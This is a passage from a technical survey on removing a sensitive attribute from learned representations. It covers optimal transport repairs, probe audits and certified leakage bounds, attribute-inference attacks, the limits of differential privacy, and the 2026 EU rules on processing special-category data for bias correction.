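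Computing an exact barycentre is difficult with many features, so they restrict the maps to affine ones, which stretch, rotate and shift the data. For a single feature the map is

$$Z=m+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_s}(X-m_s),$$

where m_s and σ_s are the group's average and standard deviation, and m and σ are the weighted averages of these over the groups. With many features, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations. The result is the true barycentre if every group follows a normal distribution. In general, it equalises only averages and covariances. For example, if one group has the values −1 and 1 with equal chance, and the other has −√2, 0 and √2 with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, both have average 0 and variance 1. The map changes nothing, and each value still reveals S.

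For partial fairness, they prove that the best path for predictions runs straight from each group's distribution to the barycentre, if unfairness is measured by the average Wasserstein distance between groups. Moving predictions halfway halves that distance and adds only a quarter of the squared error that moving them all the way would add. But other measures of unfairness may not improve. In the three-score example, halfway predictions are 0.25 for 40% of people with S=0 and 0.75 for 40% of people with S=1. A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 still has a parity gap of 0.4, the same as before.

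### What the map needs in practice

The encoder needs the sensitive attribute S for every new person, but many lenders do not record it or are not allowed to use it. Applicants may also have a reason to misreport it. In the example, a person with a score of 2 gets 2.5 by claiming S=0 and 1.5 by claiming S=1. Feldman and colleagues note that the repair can use a correlated attribute instead. The state university in Texas does something similar by admitting the top 10% of every high school, because school correlates with race. However, this equalises races only indirectly, by equalising schools.

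**People outside the sample.** With one feature, a new person's value can be repaired using their rank among the people in the sample. With several, the linear program matches only the records it was given, so it doesn't provide a repair for new people. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) constructs a smooth function that extends such a repair to them. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) learns the repair from a small research dataset and applies it to archival data.

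Estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge very slowly when there are many features, and estimating the full transport map takes at least as much data. Affine maps need only averages and covariances, but they can leave in place other dependence on the sensitive attribute.

*Optimal Transport for Fairness* makes X conditionally independent of S, meaning independent among people who share the value of a further variable. This works if that variable is known for everyone, but for equalised odds it would be the label Y, which a lender does not know when an applicant arrives.

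### Few uses for privacy

There seems to be little work that moves groups onto a barycentre to hide an attribute for privacy. The closest is *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), which uses the barycentre as a closed-form way to remove a chosen feature from data. Other privacy papers use the same mathematics for different purposes:

- *Attribute Privacy* (2020) adds noise to published statistics, with the amount set by a Wasserstein distance. An approximate distance must err on the high side, or there may be too little noise.
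- *Privacy Enhancing Machine Learning via Removal of Unwanted Dependencies* (2020) trains an encoder against a Wasserstein critic, as in the adversarial methods described earlier.
- *Differentially Private Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) protects the individual records used to compute a barycentre, which is a different goal from hiding S.

The need for S is less of an obstacle here, since users who clean their own data know their own S. A more serious problem is that the map treats the groups differently, so an attacker who knows both a person's original value and their new one may be able to work out their group. In the example, a score of 2 becomes 2.5 if S=0 and 1.5 if S=1. Over all scores, an attacker with both values guesses S correctly 85% of the time, compared with 70% from the original score alone. An encoder that takes only X as input gives such an attacker no new information about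 S.

### Similar people, different treatment

The same feature of the map also raises a fairness objection. Two applicants with a score of 2 are alike in everything the lender measures, but a lender who approves mapped values of 2.5 and above accepts one and refuses the other because of their groups. This violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions.

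Defenders of transport reply that people are similar if they have the same rank within their group. By this standard, Chzhen and colleagues' method treats similar candidates alike, because it gives those with the same rank the same salary. Xu and Strohmer call this idea proportional equality and trace it to Plato and Aristotle. They add that because transport favours the best-ranked people in every group, it prevents a known abuse of demographic parity, in which a decision-maker fills one group's quota carelessly.

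The reply is convincing if the measurement is inaccurate. If an exam understates the ability of everyone in one group by 50 points, and ability has the same distribution in both groups, rank within the group is a better guide to ability than the raw score. The reply is much weaker if the measurement is accurate. In the three-score example, everyone with a score of 3 will repay. A lender who approves only people with a new value of 3 accepts everyone with an original score of 3 and S=0, but refuses four out of five of those with the same score and S=1. Individual fairness does not settle the matter either, because it depends on a measure of similarity that is generally difficult to obtain, as De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025) note in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*.

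Feng and colleagues cite a result by Dwork and colleagues that treating similar people alike also brings approximate parity when the groups are already close. In that case the two goals conflict little, and transport moves most people only slightly.

The objection also has a legal form in the United States, where the law distinguishes unequal outcomes (disparate impact) from decisions made explicitly because of group membership (disparate treatment). In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer did not use the results of a firefighters' promotion exam that had a disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair for disparate impact must deal with this circularity. The problem applies directly to rank matching, which adjusts each person's score according to their group.

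## Testing whether the attribute is gone

Every method above can leave some dependence between Z and S, because its encoder was trained on a finite sample, with an imperfect measure of dependence, or by an optimiser that stopped early. Auditors use probes to look for any dependence that remains. A successful probe proves that Z leaks information about S. Ruling out a leak requires a certificate, which is an upper limit, valid only under certain assumptions, on what any recipient could do with Z.

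### The audit, step by step

1. **Freeze the encoder and hold out fresh people.** Their records must have played no part in training or tuning the encoder. Divide these people into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose among them and one for the final test.
2. **Train several kinds of probe from scratch.** Logistic regression, boosted decision trees, kernel classifiers and neural networks miss different patterns, as the tests of Obliviator's single-encoder version showed.
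3. **Report the strongest probe, with an interval.** Choose it on the second set and score it on the third, since the highest of several scores on the same people is partly luck. With 1,000 test people, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points. Narrowing that to ±1 point takes about 9,600 people.
4. **Compare the score with chance and with probes on the raw data.** Chance is the majority group's share for plain accuracy, and 0.5 for balanced accuracy or AUROC. If the same probes cannot predict S from the raw data either, their failure on Z is no evidence that the encoder works.
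5. **Repeat all this for every trade-off weight, over several training runs.** A larger weight on hiding S does not always reduce the leak.

If the goal is conditional independence given the task label Y, the auditor must run the probes separately for each value of Y. Otherwise a probe can succeed just by predicting Y, which conditional independence allows.

### Early warnings

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed the need for a new probe in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets with gradient reversal until the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, which was chance in their balanced data. They then froze each encoder and trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the encoder's codes for the same tweets.

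| Task and hidden attribute | New network, no removal | New network, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the new network scored even higher, at 59.7%, which is why the audit needs people whose tweets were not used to train the encoder. Larger adversaries and heavier weights helped only in some cases. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its task. The tweets that still revealed their author's race contained rarer words, perhaps because training had seldom updated how the encoder represents those words.

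Chouldechova and Roth warned in the same year that recipients with stronger models than the data producer's might recover the attribute, which makes it hard for regulators to certify cleaned data.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the problem in images and medical records too. Overlearning is their term for a network's tendency to learn attributes that its task does not require. For instance, a network they trained to tell men from women in photographs also encoded race. The table shows how often a new network correctly guessed the attribute from the original network's last layer before the output, when the original was trained with no removal method, with an adversary, and with a penalty on mutual information.

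| Attribute | Chance | No removal | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Race, from a face | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Identity, from a face | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

An earlier evaluation of the adversarial method found much less leakage because it used logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary the encoder had already learned to defeat. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks. The last row suggests that this is not true of all tasks, since the information penalty nearly hid the type of scene while accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%.

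They also trained the gender network on faces of a single race. Its codes still revealed race with 61% to 62% accuracy on new faces that included other races. A producer cannot remove an attribute that does not vary in the training data, and an auditor can test only for recorded attributes.

### Eight methods under one test

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a full audit of eight methods on six datasets: COMPAS, the Adult census records, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and newer census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because race would be hard to hide there, since simple linear models predicted it much worse than more flexible models did.

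The experiment used 15 random splits of the data for each method and dataset. Each split involved trying 100 settings of the method, keeping the one that best predicted Y, and retraining the encoder at 11 weights on fairness, from 0 to 1. An automated search then tried and tuned many kinds of classifier to find the best predictor of S from the codes. The experiment took about 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 fits within the automated searches, or about 14 for each set of codes.

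The eight methods made similarly fair decisions at similar accuracy, but their codes differed sharply:

- **Deterministic encoders with continuous codes** left S well above chance at many or all weights. This group included gradient reversal, an MMD penalty, a method based on invertible networks, and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. (The software that Cerrato and colleagues used for the prototypes releases each person's probabilities instead of drawing a prototype, the weakness described at the start.)
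- **Encoders that add randomness or round their codes coarsely** approached chance at the higher weights. This group included two variational autoencoders and a network with binary units, which worked both with and without random draws.

On COMPAS, gradient reversal gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions of all eight methods, but race could still be predicted from its codes. This can happen because a decision uses only part of what Z contains. In the three-score example, a lender who receives the raw scores and approves exactly the people with a score of 2 has a parity gap of zero, but another recipient can guess S from the same scores with 70% accuracy. Cerrato and colleagues add that a poor predictor of Y will look fair whenever Y and S are correlated, because it reproduces little of the difference between the groups.

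One weakness of the comparison is that it selected each method's settings for accuracy with the fairness weight at zero, so settings chosen to hide S might have leaked less. Randomness also did not guarantee the removal of S in earlier tests by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, where a random forest could predict sex from the representations of one of these two autoencoders.

### Why a one-to-one network keeps everything

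Cerrato and colleagues explain the failures with a theorem. If an encoder gives different inputs different codes and adds no noise, then

$$I(S;Z)=I(S;X).$$

A one-to-one encoder preserves all the information X carries about S, so I(S;Z) = I(S;X) however many layers the network has. This follows from applying the data-processing inequality in both directions. Z is computed from X alone, so I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X). Because the encoder is one-to-one, X can also be computed from Z, so I(S;X) ≤ I(S;Z).

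As stated in the paper, the theorem requires only that the activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) be one-to-one, as the sigmoid and tanh curves are. That is not enough, because the weights can merge different inputs before the activation is applied. For example, a single sigmoid unit whose only input is the second entry of the one-hot scores gives scores of 1 and 3 the same output, so S cannot be recovered from it. The proof needs each layer as a whole to be one-to-one. For a finite set of records, almost any weights satisfy this, and gradient descent is unlikely to find the exact weights that would merge two records, whereas LEACE computes such weights with a formula. With continuous data, a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can lose information through ordinary training.

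There are three further ways around the theorem:

- **ReLU units** output zero for every negative input, so they can merge records. But when X is discrete, I(S;Z) changes only in jumps, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. When Cerrato and colleagues put ReLU units into the gradient-reversal network, the probes' scores hardly changed from one weight to another.
- **Finite precision** merges codes that lie close together. Suppose an encoder sends scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 0.500, 0.900 and 0.501. The codes still carry all 0.18 bits about S, but rounding them to two decimals removes the leak.
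- **Added noise** has a similar effect. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on those three codes, the best guess of S is right only 50.1% of the time. A recipient who can request many codes for the same person can average the noise away, however, so the auditor should give the probe as many codes per person as a recipient could collect.

The same example shows that the theorem does not predict probe results. A probe that responds smoothly to Z will give nearly the same output for 0.500 and 0.501, so it will detect almost no leak. Near-chance scores for a deterministic encoder may therefore mean that S is still in the codes but has become hard to extract.

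### What recent encoders still leak

Methods have improved since the early warnings. In 2026 Parikh and colleagues trained five probes (a logistic regression, a boosted tree and three neural networks) on separate data and reported the strongest probe's score. The figures below are for marginal removal at full or nearly full strength. The last column converts each probe score into a limit on unfair decisions.

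| Data | AUROC for S, ordinary network | AUROC for S, after removal | Parity gap this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| American census | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Communities | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The conversion uses the curve that plots a probe's true positive rate against its false positive rate, whose area is the AUROC. For the best possible probe, the curve bends only one way and passes through the point where the two rates differ by the largest achievable parity gap. The area under it is therefore at least half of one plus that gap, so

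$$\text{parity gap}\le 2\times\text{AUROC}-1.$$

The best tabular encoders, at 0.52 to 0.58, are close to independence but not fully independent, and the X-ray encoders are further away. If a stronger probe exists, the true limits are higher. Parikh and colleagues also selected the encoder settings with the lowest probe scores, which can make the remaining leak look smaller than it is.

Tests on text show a similar improvement. Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear probes after every round of removal and recorded the highest accuracy among them. Of the methods they compared, only Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance.

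### Why a failed probe is not proof

A probe's accuracy is a lower limit on the best accuracy any classifier could reach, and the gap can be very large. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) reports attacks on three adversarial methods, using the Adult census records. Probes from the same family as the training adversary predicted sex from Roy and Boddeti's codes with 50.0% accuracy. After simple preprocessing of the codes, probes reached 85.2%. For the method of Madras and colleagues, a larger network raised the accuracy from 72.1% to 84.6%.

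Song and Shmatikov had found something similar with a technique they call de-censoring. The attacker trains a separate network to predict S from the original data, then learns to translate the cleaned codes into that network's internal features. When S was race in face photographs, this raised the attacker's accuracy on adversarially cleaned codes from 53.3% to 59.4%. Translation cannot add information about S, so the codes must already have contained the information that the first probe missed.

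No list of probes can prove that the attribute is gone. Suppose Z consists of 40 bits that are random except that the number of ones is even for everyone with S=0 and odd for everyone with S=1. Any 39 of the bits are independent of S. Trees and neural networks trained on data from a few thousand people will almost certainly predict S no better than chance, but a recipient who knows the rule can determine S without error. An encoder is unlikely to learn this pattern by accident, but a dishonest data producer could build it in.

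### Certificates from known densities

A certificate gives an upper limit on how accurately any probe can recover the attribute, whereas a trained probe gives only a lower limit. If no probe can exceed a balanced accuracy b, then no decision made from Z can have a parity gap above 2b − 1, by the bound of McNamara and colleagues. Computing b is difficult. The best probe picks the group in which a code is more likely, but for an ordinary network nobody can work out those likelihoods, because many inputs may lead to the same code.

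Balunović and colleagues solve this with normalizing flows, the invertible networks that Parikh and colleagues later used. One flow, f₀, encodes people with S=0, and another, f₁, encodes people with S=1. If p_s is the density of the original data in group s, the density of its codes is

$$p_{Z_s}(z)=p_s\big(f_s^{-1}(z)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The first factor is the density at the one input that leads to z, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. Once the density of each group's codes is known, sampling can estimate the total variation distance Δ between the two groups' codes. No probe can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2. Under the paper's sampling bound, estimating Δ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 87,000 samples from each group, which can be drawn from the density models.

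Each flow is one-to-one, but the pair can still hide S because people from different groups can share a code. The encoder needs everyone's S to do this. For categorical data, the pair that best hides S matches the most common record in one group with the most common in the other, and so on down the ranking. In the three-score example, this pairs a score of 1 when S=0 with a score of 3 when S=1. The codes then have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one group and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other, so Δ = 0.1 and no probe can exceed 55% accuracy. But this matching gives people who will repay the same code as people who will not, so the best prediction of Y is right only 70% of the time, the same as predicting no for everyone. Matching only people with the same predicted label restores perfect accuracy on Y but raises the limit on probes to 70%. Balunović and colleagues choose between the two matchings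 at random, with a probability that sets the trade-off between hiding S and predicting Y.

On the Adult records, the method certified a limit of 61.1% for probes, and the strongest one trained reached 59.6%. Accuracy on income was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. The loss of accuracy was much larger on a dataset of crime rates, where reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

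The certificate assumes that the estimated densities are correct. If each is within 0.05 of the true density in total variation, the true Δ can exceed the certified one by up to 0.10, which would raise the limit for the Adult records from 61% to 66%. Usually nobody can compute the error in the estimates. Balunović and colleagues found that their limits held against the probes they trained, which supports the estimates but is again evidence from probes.

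### Certificates from a finite set of codes

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, object that high-confidence density estimates exist only under restrictive assumptions, for instance that the density changes smoothly. They ask for a certificate that holds with a stated probability for the actual finite sample, assumes nothing about the shape of the data or about the recipient's model, and comes out below 1 on real data. (A parity gap can never exceed 1, so a higher limit is worthless.)

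They restrict the encoder to a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same code. The best probe's balanced accuracy b is then the short sum given earlier for the best guess of S, and each term can be estimated by counting people. Confidence intervals around the counts give an upper limit b* on b, and the certificate is 2b* − 1. For equalised odds, the same calculation applies within each task label.

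Such a limit is tighter when there are fewer codes, but using fewer codes also discards more of the differences between people. A simple version applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to every way of dividing the codes into two sets. With 5,000 people from each group and 95% confidence, it adds 0.03 to the measured total variation for three codes and 0.12 for a hundred.

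Jovanović and colleagues report accuracy and fairness comparable to those of earlier methods, and some of their certified limits were below the gaps measured for other methods. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* later reported less favourable results for FARE, which reliably kept unfairness within the required limits but whose certificates were often several times larger than those limits. When recipients reused codes trained for one medical task to predict patients' age, FARE was among the least accurate methods. FARE still has the weakest assumptions of the three, since it needs only a random sample from the population that recipients will serve.

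### Certificates with a chosen confidence level

FRG, the method in that 2025 paper, lets the user set in advance the largest acceptable parity gap ε and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. Before an encoder is released, FRG tests it on a tenth of the training data. It computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often the adversary predicts "S=1". The encoder passes only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

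Passing the test with a small ε requires data from many people. If the adversary gives each answer about half the time and the measured gap is 0.02, passing with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.1 takes roughly 3,400 people from each group. FRG does not test another encoder on the same data after a failure, because repeated attempts would invalidate the guarantee. If each unfair encoder has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven passes is 52%.

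In tests with δ = 0.1 on Adult, insurance patients' records and newer Californian census data, FRG returned an encoder and the parity gap stayed within ε, each in at least 90% of runs. Six earlier methods either exceeded ε more often or predicted less accurately. The loss in accuracy relative to FARE was smallest when ε was small. But each setting had only 20 runs, too few to confirm a 10% failure rate. A method that failed 20% of the time would still fail at most twice in 20 runs about one time in five.

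FRG's limits are tighter than FARE's partly because FRG assumes more. Its proof requires the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence level therefore covers sampling error but not leaks that the network missed, such as the one in the 40-bit example. The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which needs a large sample. Because demographic parity does not involve Y, the guarantee still holds if recipients change which labels they predict, but it can fail if the distribution of X or S changes.

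## What a cleaned representation protects and what it does not

A code that is independent of S both gives demographic parity and prevents attribute inference. In practice, a code can achieve one goal without the other, because the independence is usually approximate and the attacker often has information besides the code.

### Fairness training as a defence against inference

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, tested whether training a model for parity also protects privacy. Their attacker guesses S from the trained target model's predictions alone, using a second model trained on other people from the same population whose S is known. They used 30,940 census records, 6,172 COMPAS records, 15,830 records of American patients and 8,212 photographs of faces. S was race or sex, and the target models did not receive it as an input.

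Earlier attacks of this kind looked weak because they used a fixed threshold of 0.5. About 90% of people in the census data are white, so an attack with that threshold predicts "white" for almost everyone, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Aalmoes and colleagues moved the threshold to balance the two kinds of error. On the census data, this raised balanced accuracy from 50% to 61% for race and from 56% to 68% for sex.

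For an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no decision, they prove an exact limit:

$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(1+\text{parity gap}).$$

This is the earlier cap on the parity gap in reverse. It is exact here because an attacker who sees only one bit, the approval decision, can do no better than guess one group for approvals and the other for denials.

The team then trained models with two fairness algorithms. Exponentiated gradient descent produces a set of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision, so that approval rates match on average. Adversarial debiasing applies the adversarial training described earlier to the model's predictions. Both brought the attack's accuracy close to 50%, even when the model was trained on Alabama's census data and the attacker's records came from another state. Exponentiated gradient descent reduced accuracy on the main task by 15% on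 the census data and 5% on the patient data. Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that the privacy protection doesn't reduce accuracy any further than fairness already does.

This holds for an attacker who sees only one answer per person. Suppose there are four scores, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one group and the reverse in the other, and a randomised model approves people with these scores with probabilities 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. It approves 40% of each group, so an attacker learns nothing about S from a single answer. But if the model makes a new random draw for every query, an attacker can repeat the query to estimate a person's approval probability, work out their score from it, and guess S with 70% accuracy.

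Nor does the defence help against someone who already holds X and can guess S from the record itself.

### An audit with a less reassuring result

The same team's *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) turns the attack into an auditing tool for model builders. To estimate the worst case, the builder trains the model with S as an input and then measures how well the attack recovers S. With a threshold that balances the two kinds of error, the attack's balanced accuracy across five datasets was 55% to 83% for race (age in the credit data) and 56% to 67% for sex.

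A second version of the attack, which chooses its threshold by precision and recall, is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives it a balanced accuracy of 83% for race on the census data when S is not an input, but the precision and recall in the same table imply about 50%, which is chance. The 83% matches plain accuracy, and always answering "white" would score 90% on that measure.

*DIKAIOS* found that the risk left by the two fairness algorithms varies widely with group sizes, so builders can't assume that fairness training hides S. This seems to conflict with the other paper, which tested the same two algorithms. Different fairness constraints may explain part of the conflict. *DIKAIOS* describes exponentiated gradient descent with a condition on the task label, as in equalised odds, while the other paper's main tests used demographic parity.

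### Equalised odds and the leak through Y

Conditional independence lets a recipient learn about S through Y, as noted earlier. With the parity gap that equalised odds produces, the limit above becomes

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|\pi_1-\pi_0|\,(\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate})$$

for any useful predictor. Aalmoes and colleagues measured base-rate gaps between 0.05 and 0.27 on three of their datasets. A perfect predictor would therefore let the attacker reach about 53% to 64%. They describe equalised odds as reducing the risk without removing it.

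A whole representation shows the same leak. After conditional removal, Parikh and colleagues could still predict S with an AUROC of 0.68 on the Dutch census and 0.74 on the communities data, compared with 0.52 and 0.55 after marginal removal. Among people with the same label, the AUROCs after conditional removal were only 0.56 and 0.57. In the Dutch data, predicting S from the true label alone would give an AUROC of 0.71, so the label can account for the whole leak.

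Whether such a leak matters depends on the goal. Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to recover S does not by itself explain unfairness, because features a task needs may correlate with S. For privacy, recovering S is itself the harm. A bank that uses one model needs that model's decisions to be fair, and it can replace the model if they are not. But once a person's religion has leaked, they cannot take the information back, and anyone who receives the representation and has a better probe can cause the leak.

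### Averages and the worst-off person

Demographic parity compares averages over groups, while privacy often concerns the most exposed person. One measure that comes closer to this concern is maximal leakage:

$$\mathcal L(S\to Z)=\log_2\sum_z\max_s P(z\mid s).$$

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply an attacker's chance of correctly guessing the answer to any question about S. For the raw scores in the running example, this factor is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4, which gives 0.49 bits. The chance that the best guess of S is correct rises by the same factor, from 50% to 70%.

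Unlike mutual information, maximal leakage does not shrink when a value of S is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease and Z reveals exactly who. Mutual information is only 0.011 bits, because for most people Z confirms what an attacker would have guessed anyway. Maximal leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no attribute.

For two groups, though, the sum equals one plus total variation, so maximal leakage ranks encoders in the same order as the cap on the parity gap. Both can be small even when a release fully reveals S for some people. The earlier release that discloses S for a random one person in a thousand has a maximal leakage of 0.0014 bits, and no decision based on it can have a parity gap above 0.001, so a fairness regulator has little to object to. But in a population of a million, it reveals S for about 1,000 people.

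Protecting the people whose sensitive attribute S the release discloses requires a limit on each code z separately, for example on the largest ratio P(s|z)/P(s). With two groups of equal size, this ratio is 2, its maximum, for those people and 1 for everyone else, whose codes reveal nothing about S. Under such a limit, a producer cannot offset a few severe leaks with many harmless codes.

### Differential privacy protects something else

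Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change what an algorithm publishes. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set A of outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in A)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in A).$$

Differential privacy permits inference from population patterns by design. Suppose a bureau counts 10,000 people by S and score, adds random noise to each count and publishes the table. Noise that typically shifts a count by about one person is enough for ε = 1 if the two datasets being compared differ by one added or removed person. Anyone can still read from the table that about 83% of people with a score of 3 have S=1. A recipient who knows your score can then guess your S, whether or not your record was in the data. Aalmoes and colleagues likewise note that attackers can infer sensitive attributes accurately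 even under differential privacy.

Independence from S does not give differential privacy either. The code that records whether the score is 2 reveals nothing about S, but it reveals with certainty whether a particular person scored 2. Changing that person's score to or from 2 changes the published code, so no finite ε satisfies the definition.

Local differential privacy is a stricter version in which each person's code must satisfy the inequality for any two possible records. This limits leakage of S, because the odds on S can change by at most a factor of e^ε, but it hides everything else about the person just as much. In the running example, the standard way to achieve ε = 1 is to publish the true score with probability 0.58 and each of the other two with probability 0.21.

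| Release | Bits kept about the score | Best guess of S |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy score, ε = 1 | 0.18 | 57% |
| Whether the score is 2 | 0.88 | 50% |

The targeted code keeps about five times as much information as the noisy score and hides S better. But unlike the targeted code, the noisy score gives some protection to attributes that nobody listed.

Aalmoes and colleagues cite a proof that differential privacy is incompatible with exact group fairness. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a model that a differentially private algorithm could output for one dataset must also be a possible output for every other. If the algorithm may output only models that are exactly fair on the data at hand, each model must be fair on every possible dataset, and only trivial models are. Approximate fairness avoids this. They also cite evidence that fairness training makes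 it easier to tell whether a person's record was in the training data, especially for minorities. A likely cause is that equalising a small group's results gives each of its few records more influence on the model.

The two protections can work together if they apply at different stages. A producer can use the bureau's noisy table, instead of the raw counts, to build an encoder that hides S. Further processing cannot weaken differential privacy, so the encoder reveals little about anyone in the sample, and its codes reveal little about the S of the people it later encodes. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to prediction, presenting two algorithms that aim at equalised odds while keeping the training records of S differentially private. *Differentially Private Wasserstein Barycenters*, mentioned earlier, provides a component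 for combining the two protections in transport methods.

### What stays exposed

Identity is the clearest example of what a cleaned representation doesn't protect. Removing information about a person's politics from a list of their film ratings doesn't make the list less distinctive. An attacker could still match it to a public profile, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with the Netflix records, and then look up the person's politics elsewhere.

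A representation that is independent of S can still reveal **attributes that nobody named** if they have their own link to X. Suppose that half the people in the three-score example have a disability, and that 50% of them score 2, compared with 10% of everyone else. The leak-free code is still independent of S, because 30% of each group defined by S scores 2, but a recipient can use it to guess disability with 70% accuracy.

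Combinations of attributes can leak even when each attribute is hidden. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, with a representation Z that is 1 for older men and younger women and 0 for the others. Z is independent of sex and of age, but it narrows a person's possible groups from four to two, and a recipient who knows the person's age can work out their sex. To prevent this, the producer must treat the combination as a single attribute with four values. The number of values doubles with each further yes-or-no attribute. Ten such attributes give 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people has fewer than ten per group on average, far too few to check independence.

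**S itself** can reappear when a recipient links Z to other data W. The total leak is

$$I(S;Z,W)=I(S;W)+I(S;Z\mid W),$$

and making I(S;Z) zero controls neither term. In the running example, a lender who learns only that a borrower did not repay puts the chance of S=1 at 36%. If the lender also has the leak-free code, the chance becomes 50% for a borrower who scored 2 and 25% for one who did not. The code was useless for guessing S on its own but becomes informative beside the repayment record.

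### General-purpose language models

These gaps widen when a model has too many possible uses to list. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines several definitions of fairness, including fair representations, and argues that each one either does not extend logically to general-purpose language models or is infeasible in practice. The main obstacles are the unstructured text that the models learn from and the number of combinations of populations, uses and sensitive attributes. A model also needs some of these attributes to do its work, since many translations depend on the speaker's gender and much medical advice depends on the patient's sex.

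Newer work narrows this argument but doesn't overturn it. The 2026 résumé studies support it: language models inferred ethnicity from hobbies and volunteering even after the researchers had removed names. But Akbari and colleagues brought gender close to chance in embeddings of biographies, and Kenfack and colleagues' FairTFM reduces sensitive information in unseen tables. In both cases, someone first names the attribute and supplies examples of people whose S is known. The argument still looks right about a model that is fair for every group and use at once, but too pessimistic about removing one named attribute from one kind of data.

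### Somebody must collect S

Every method in this field needs data on people whose S is known, both to fit the encoder and to test it. An organisation that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity must start recording it to remove it from the representation. It then holds a file linking each person to the attribute, and a breach of that file would do more damage than the leak the encoder prevents.

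The producer can limit the danger by using volunteers, as Salamatian and colleagues suggest, or by leaving the file with a trusted third party. But volunteers may differ from everyone else. For instance, people who publish their politics may watch more political television than people who keep them private, so an encoder fitted to the first group may not hide the second group's politics.

Errors in the recorded sensitive attribute, S, make leaks look smaller. Suppose that 10% of the S labels are wrong at random. With two equal groups, a true gap of 0.10 in approval rates appears as 0.08. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the same gap appears as about 0.03, because most people recorded in the small group actually belong to the large one. An auditor who ignores these errors will pass encoders that should fail, most often when one group is small.

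### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

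In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU's data protection bodies recommended limiting it to narrowly defined cases where bias poses a serious risk of harm, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The Council, which represents the member states, restored a requirement of strict necessity, as reported in SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

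The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It replaces the old exception with a new Article 4a, which covers all providers and deployers but creates no new duty for the added ones to look for bias. They may use special categories of data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

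- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security protect the data, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or has access to them;
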